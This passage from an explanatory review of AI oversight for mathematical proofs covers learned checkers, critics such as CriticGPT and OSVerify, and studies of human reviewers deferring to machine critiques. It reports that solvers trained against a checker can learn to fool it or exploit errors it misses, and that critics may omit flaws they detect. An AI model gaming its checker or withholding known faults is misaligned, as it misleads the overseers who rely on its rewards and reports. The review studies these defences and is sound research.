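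DeepSeek's solver and checker are closely related because the solver starts each round from the checker's weights, and from the second round on, the checker starts from a model that combines solving and checking skills. NVIDIA's checkers are versions of the model that writes the proofs, and one of them was trained on proofs from DeepSeek's model, so systems from different companies may also share some tendencies.

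Related models can also distort a benchmark. To train the checker for their university test, Kong and colleagues used repaired proofs that strong models, including GPT-5.5, had approved. GPT-5.5's top score on the test may well reflect its ability, but the checker could also have learned some of GPT-5.5's standards.

### Defences and how well they work

Retraining the checker on the solver's latest work has the most direct support. In experiments by Kirchner and colleagues, checkers that had seen earlier deceptions took longer to fool. The experiments covered school problems and a few kinds of attack, and they relied on an answer key that could expose the deceptions. DeepSeek also retrained its checker, but Shao and colleagues don't compare the resulting solver with one trained against a fixed checker. Without a key or an expert, retraining can't correct an error that the checker misses on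 every reading.

Rewarding the checker for its reasons makes its criticisms more trustworthy, within the limits already described. In olympiads, proofs that won unanimous approval from many readings usually turned out to be right. But repeated readings by one model often miss the same errors, so 64 approvals are much weaker evidence than 64 independent ones. If the unanimous verdict becomes the reward, the solver also trains against a fixed standard and may learn to exploit the errors it misses.

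A checker from another model family should help because it is less likely to share the solver's misconceptions. Goel and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained stronger models on labels from weaker ones. Across 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks, the stronger model gained more when the two had made less similar mistakes at the start. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after they allowed for differences in accuracy. If capable models continue to grow more alike, this defence will weaken while people come to depend on it more.

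A developer can also keep a second checker out of the reward and use it only to monitor training. If the reward keeps rising while the second checker's scores fall, the solver is probably exploiting the first checker. This takes little extra compute and catches faults that only the first checker has, but errors that both checkers miss will raise both scores.

Formal proof avoids most of the problem, because the Lean kernel checks inferences by fixed rules and has no learned standards for a solver to exploit. It is also a practical source of rewards. Shao and colleagues note that the formal prover Seed-Prover solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO. A solver can still earn reward by proving a badly translated statement, and this reward doesn't teach it to write sound proofs in prose.

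For proofs written in prose, the surest test is to have experts mark fresh samples throughout training and see whether their marks rise along with the checker's. Kirchner and colleagues could run an equivalent test on school problems by using an answer key instead of experts. Experts marked DeepSeek's and NVIDIA's contest proofs only at the end, so their marks show that the finished systems were good but not how much more training was possible before the checkers became unreliable.

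## Human reviewers working with machine critics

Experts who mark a solver's proofs could use a critic to help find errors. The case for using critics in oversight depends on this making the experts better reviewers, which a critic's benchmark score doesn't show. A critic that catches 80 percent of errors adds little if the reviewer would have caught the same ones. It can make the review worse if the reviewer believes its false alarms, or reads less closely because the critic found nothing. To measure the effect on reviewers, researchers have to give the critic to some and withhold it from others.

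### Critiques of summaries

An early experiment in giving reviewers machine-written critiques used summaries rather than proofs. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) had people look for faults in short answers to questions about a passage, such as what the story's setting is. Some of them also saw eight critiques from a language model, which they could adopt with a click and then edit. These people listed about 50 percent more faults than people who worked alone. They took slightly longer because they had more to write, and they edited only 15.3 percent of the critiques they adopted.

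A longer list of complaints could just contain more bad ones. The researchers therefore had some writers hide a flaw in their answers. The writers later checked whether reviewers had found the flaw and which complaints were valid.

| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer found the hidden flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Share of complaints that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid complaints per answer | 0.62 | 0.96 |

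People were much more likely to find the hidden flaw with a critic's help, though they still missed it more than half the time. The share of their complaints that were valid barely changed, but they listed more complaints, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39 per answer. The task was also fairly easy and took people ten minutes at most, so a critic could save them little time.

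Saunders and colleagues also tested whether the model's critiques left out flaws that the model could detect. The model wrote two answers to the same question, and the researchers compared two ways of picking the better one. They used either the model's score for whether an answer had a flaw or its written critiques, with a person judging how serious the critiques were. On summaries, picking by score gave better answers, and the gap between the two methods didn't shrink in larger models.

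This is a problem for oversight because a reviewer can't act on a flaw the critic never mentions. But the score may have reflected something other than knowledge of the flaw, such as recognition of the style of a writer whose answers were often weak. On addition and reading-comprehension problems, the critiques did better than the score, so the gap depends on the task.

### CriticGPT

Two years later, in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tried a harder task, reviewing code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs and describe each as if they had caught it in a review. The contractors also tested each bug on an existing critic, which was supposed to miss it at least once in three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, already knowing what a good critique should mention. OpenAI used these rankings to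 train CriticGPT, a critic from the GPT-4 family.

CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than human reviewers did. The reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers found fewer bugs mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries. These were the people OpenAI used to check ChatGPT's work, though the paper acknowledges that better reviewers surely exist.

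The researchers also compared people alone, CriticGPT alone and the two together, using bugs that ChatGPT itself had made and a person had already caught. Reviewers working with CriticGPT started from its draft and could delete, edit or add comments.

| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
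| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

Human reviewers improved the critic's reviews mostly by removing bad complaints. They often deleted its comments but less often added their own. This was still useful because a critic can usually find more real bugs only by making more false claims, and the reviewers and critic together achieved a better balance between the two than the critic could alone.

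OpenAI's announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), puts the benefit more simply: people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This means another contractor preferred the assisted critique in about 60 percent of comparisons, not that people found 60 percent more bugs. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's unassisted critiques to human ones about 63 percent of the time, so adding a person didn't make the critiques more popular. OpenAI also acknowledges that people sometimes made mistakes after seeing bugs that the critic had invented.

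McAleese and colleagues, who developed CriticGPT, got a worse result on difficult competition programming problems. Contractors saw two programs, one that passed all the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the right one without running either. Seeing a critique of each program didn't help them significantly. The researchers suspect that the critic had too little computing time, since it got only one attempt while the solver had needed many to find a working program. The critic was an early version, so the result is weak evidence about current models. But the task resembles the review of a hard proof more closely than ordinary code review does.

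### Proofs

A brief search found no experiment that compares people reviewing mathematical proofs with and without a machine critic. One may exist, but for now estimates of the time saved, the errors caught and the errors wrongly accepted must rely on less direct evidence.

The closest controlled study, *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (2026), measured how accurately and quickly seven people translated six proofs into the formal language Lean, with AI tools in one week and without them in the other. However, a tool that speeds up writing Lean code might not help someone find a gap in a proof written in prose.

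*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) studies a task closer to review, but its mathematics questions come from China's university entrance examination. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, answered 46.1 percent of them correctly. People who critiqued its answers reached 53.1 percent, and people who assessed the model's own critiques reached 56.3 percent. These percentages match 59, 68 and 72 correct answers out of 128, so the last improvement may amount to four answers.

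*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system in which a model searches for possible errors in a whole proof and in smaller pieces of it. A second step then judges each alleged error separately. This division seems to help. On research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120b separated good from bad much better when it judged specific complaints than whole proofs (0.90 against 0.68 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5). A human reviewer might also benefit from a specific complaint, but the experiment tested only models.

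OSVerify reported a mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), experts confirmed these mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision. In another case, GPT-6 Pro repaired a proof after OSVerify found a major error. Three further AI reviews approved the repaired proof, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated it.

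In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two experts reviewed 29 alleged errors and confirmed 26. The other three were false alarms, raised because the checker compared the proofs with a more extensive human version and treated an unnecessary case as missing. The experts saw the checker's analysis along with each proof, which may have made them more likely to agree with the checker.

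These cases show that critics can find real errors that other reviews miss, but not how many errors the experts would have found alone or how long that would have taken. Critics can also accept flawed solutions and reject sound ones. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a critic that accepted a solution that relied on a claim the cited references didn't prove. Human referees later rejected that solution. On another problem, the critic rejected every version of a solution that the referees considered correct apart from needing minor revisions.

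### Deferring to the critic

Studies of other kinds of work show more directly what people do with a machine's advice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) picked questions on which GPT-5-mini was unsure and showed people its two most likely answers, with explanations. People's accuracy rose from 28.4 to 38.3 percent, just above the model's own 37.7. They gained 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The help mostly led people to accept correct suggestions, but oversight also requires them to reject incorrect ones.

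How the machine presents its advice matters. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately people and a fact-checking model judged 1,918 factual sentences written by Google's Gemini. The model judged 87.7 percent correctly, compared with 80.6 percent for a majority vote of people. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, people were right 71.3 percent of the time and the model 60.5 percent. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the model's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. Accuracy reached 91.3 percent when people could also see the search results and evidence the model had found.

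People relied on the model too much when they saw its verdict and confidence. Showing only the evidence helped when the model was right and did no harm when it was wrong. A critic for proofs could likewise point to a step and suggest a value to test, without saying that the proof is wrong. The benefit may not last, though. As people improved with practice, the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading forms of help made them less accurate.

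Results from professional work are mixed:

- In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), help with court cases raised accuracy by 6.0 percent and cut reviewing time by over 25 percent.
- In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judging tutors' responses took longer with AI help and were mostly less accurate than the AI alone.
- In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), specialists marking brief awakenings in sleep recordings usually did no better with AI than the AI did alone on individual events, and some accepted its false detections.

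The tutoring and sleep results are fairly typical. *READY or Not* (2026) cites an analysis of 106 studies in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They can still do better than people without AI, but if the critic is the better reviewer, adding a person may lower accuracy.

A shared critic can also make reviewers less independent. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a machine-learning paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower spread could easily be chance. But if the critique did pull the ratings together, the four reviewers' agreement is much weaker evidence than it appears.

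Some people have the opposite problem and hardly delegate at all. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), researchers asked people to oversee an AI system that graded students' tests. Most participants set out to grade every test themselves and compare their grades with the system's. This protects against deference, but it takes at least as long as grading without the system.

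### An example in reviewer hours

Suppose, using invented numbers, that reviewers have 100 proofs, 80 sound and 20 flawed. Reading a proof in full takes 5 hours, and a reviewer who reads a flawed one finds the flaw 70 percent of the time. A critic makes a correct complaint about 12 of the flawed proofs and a false one about 16 of the sound proofs. Confirming a correct complaint takes 1 hour, refuting a false one takes 3, and reviewers who check a complaint always judge it correctly.

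| How the reviewers work | Hours | Flawed proofs missed | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything without the critic | 500 | 6 | 0 |
| Check only the critic's complaints | 60 | 8 | 0 |
| Check the complaints, then read the other 88 proofs | 500 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Accept all the critic's verdicts | 0 | 8 | 16 |

Checking the complaints takes 12 × 1 + 16 × 3 = 60 hours, of which false alarms account for 48. Reading the remaining 88 proofs takes another 440 hours. The critic therefore saves no time, but it more than halves the number of missed errors, assuming that the flaws it misses are no harder for people to find than the ones it catches.

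Checking only the complaints is much faster, saving the reviewers 440 hours, but it lets two more flawed proofs through. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, argues that any claim about time saved should include the number of extra errors missed, and proposes a break-even figure per error. Here, the shortcut is worthwhile if each of the two extra flawed proofs takes less than 220 hours to put right. That may be true for an exercise sheet but is less likely for a theorem that other mathematicians will build on.

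The calculation changes when sound proofs are rare, as they are among attempts at an open problem. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the number of proofs that people must review for each sound one they receive. If p is the share of sound proofs, a the share of sound proofs that the checker accepts and b the share of flawed proofs that it rejects, the number is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − b) / (pa).

On research-level proofs, with the checker set to accept 95 percent of the sound ones, repeated voting by gpt-oss-120b rejected 35.9 percent of the flawed proofs, and OSVerify with the same model rejected 58.0 percent. If one attempt in 20 is sound, people would have to review about 13.8 proofs for each sound one after voting and 9.4 after OSVerify. If each review takes 5 hours, that is 69 hours after voting and 47 after OSVerify. Nie and colleagues report that OSVerify reduced the number of flawed proofs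 needing review by an average of 46 percent across their tests. They calculated this from benchmark results, so it doesn't show how real reviewers would spend their time.

### Beyond mathematics

Critics also find real errors in scientific papers. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers on artificial intelligence, and experts confirmed 263, or 83 percent, which is close to the 26 out of 29 for mathematical proofs. Both figures measure only how many of the reported mistakes were real, so a critic that reported one obvious mistake and missed ten subtle ones would score 100 percent. The experts also disagreed about which mistakes were substantive, and such disagreement is likely to be a bigger problem in science than in mathematics.

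Lightman and colleagues tested their step scorer on exam questions, including some in physics and chemistry. But that test measured only whether the final answers were correct, and most scientific work has no answer key.

McAleese and colleagues tested a version of CriticGPT on general ChatGPT answers that a person had rated "flawless", most of them unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24 percent of cases. Without critiques, a second person gave a similarly poor rating only 6 percent of the time. The critic had probably found some real faults. But the 24 percent covers only answers it had flagged, and people had just read its argument against them, so selection or persuasion may explain some of the difference.

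These explanations are hard to separate without an independent record of the errors in each answer. When contractors rated critiques of code, they agreed more about the critiques' quality if they had a description of a known bug. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides annotated errors for this kind of test, but someone has to identify the errors first.

Checking the parts separately may also work less well for deception than for proofs. Xu and colleagues had a model split questions into smaller ones and pass those it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but did not raise it on three tests of detecting deception. The researchers suspect that the smaller questions captured a conversation's topic but lost the signs of deception. An invalid step in a proof usually has a definite location that a critic can point to, whereas deception may show only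 in how several individually harmless statements fit together.
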